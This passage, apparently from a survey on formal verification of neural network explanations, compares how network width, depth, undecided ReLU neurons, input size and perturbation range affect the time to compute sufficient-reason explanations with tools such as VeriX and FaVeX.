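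The exact stage removed fewer than nine pixels on average in every case. On the convolutional GTSRB network, it took 131 seconds and removed none. At these ranges, this slow stage mostly confirms the result already obtained from the bounds. The two methods can still produce different minimal reasons, and FAME's was longer on the fully connected GTSRB network.

### Depth, width or undecided neurons

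Networks of different sizes usually differ in several ways at once. In the FaVeX table, for example, the second network is five times as wide as the first, and its input pixels can also change twice as much. A few experiments are more controlled. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) timed VeriX on MNIST networks with different numbers of layers. It also enlarged the images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels while keeping two hidden layers of 50 neurons.

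| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 neurons per layer (Wu and colleagues) | two hidden layers, dataset, ε | 2.7 to 3.8 times as long |
| 10% to 90% of neurons left after merging (Bassan and colleagues) | depth, dataset, ε | each check about 3 times as long on MNIST, 8 times on GTSRB |
| Number of layers (*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*) | dataset | moderate growth |
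| ε from 0.007 to 0.012 (Bassan and colleagues) | network and dataset | twice as long |
| 100 to 2,500 pixels (*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*) | hidden layers | longer, with up to 25 times as many checks |

Tripling the width raised the number of possible on/off patterns from 2^20 to 2^60, but the running time grew only about as fast as the number of neurons, so the verifier must have skipped nearly all the patterns.

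The total number of ReLU neurons doesn't reliably predict running time either. Wu and colleagues also timed explanations for a convolutional network whose convolutional layers are linear, so it has 20 ReLU neurons, the same number as their smallest fully connected network. At ε = 0.03, explanations for the convolutional network took 31 times as long as for the fully connected one on MNIST, and 77 times as long on images from an aircraft taxiing system. The convolutional layers add no ReLU neurons, but they make every calculation larger.

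De Palma and colleagues consider the number of undecided neurons, those that act non-linearly, to be the main source of difficulty, which fits how branch and bound works. Bassan and colleagues likewise attribute their small speedup on a language benchmark, from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds, to its few non-linear neurons. But this evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments relates run time to the number of undecided neurons, and the one that varies ε on a fixed network uses sigmoid neurons, which don't switch on and off.

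The effect of depth is even harder to isolate, because adding a layer also adds neurons. A fair test would compare, for example, two layers of 60 neurons with six layers of 20, at equal accuracy and with the same ε. Depth may also have a separate effect through the bounds, since each layer's bounds carry over errors from the layer before. Boumazouza and colleagues report that the gap between their bounds and the true outputs widens with depth. They still obtained sufficient reasons for a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 that exact methods could not handle.

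### Fast runs and worst-case hardness

Checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, but that result concerns the hardest networks of each size. In the hardness proofs, a network may have a single bad completion among 2^100. Trained image classifiers are rarely like this. A simple local search often finds a counterexample if there is one, and the bounds are often enough to prove that none exists. FaVeX gains much of its speed from better local search. On GTSRB images with two layers of 50 neurons, the restricted search alone cut the average time from 275 seconds to 55.

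Limiting ε helps in practice because it leaves fewer neurons undecided, but Froese and colleagues proved that checking remains coNP-hard however small the range is.

The two convolutional networks in the FaVeX experiments were trained with methods designed to make robustness easy to prove. Similar networks of the same depth and width could be harder to explain if they were trained in the ordinary way.

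Because each check has a time limit, the hardness of explaining large networks leads to unresolved checks and longer reasons instead of endless runs. The deletion algorithm makes one check per pixel, so with 784 pixels and 60 seconds per check, it finishes within about 13 hours on any network. Run times for large networks therefore mean little without the number of checks the verifier left unresolved.
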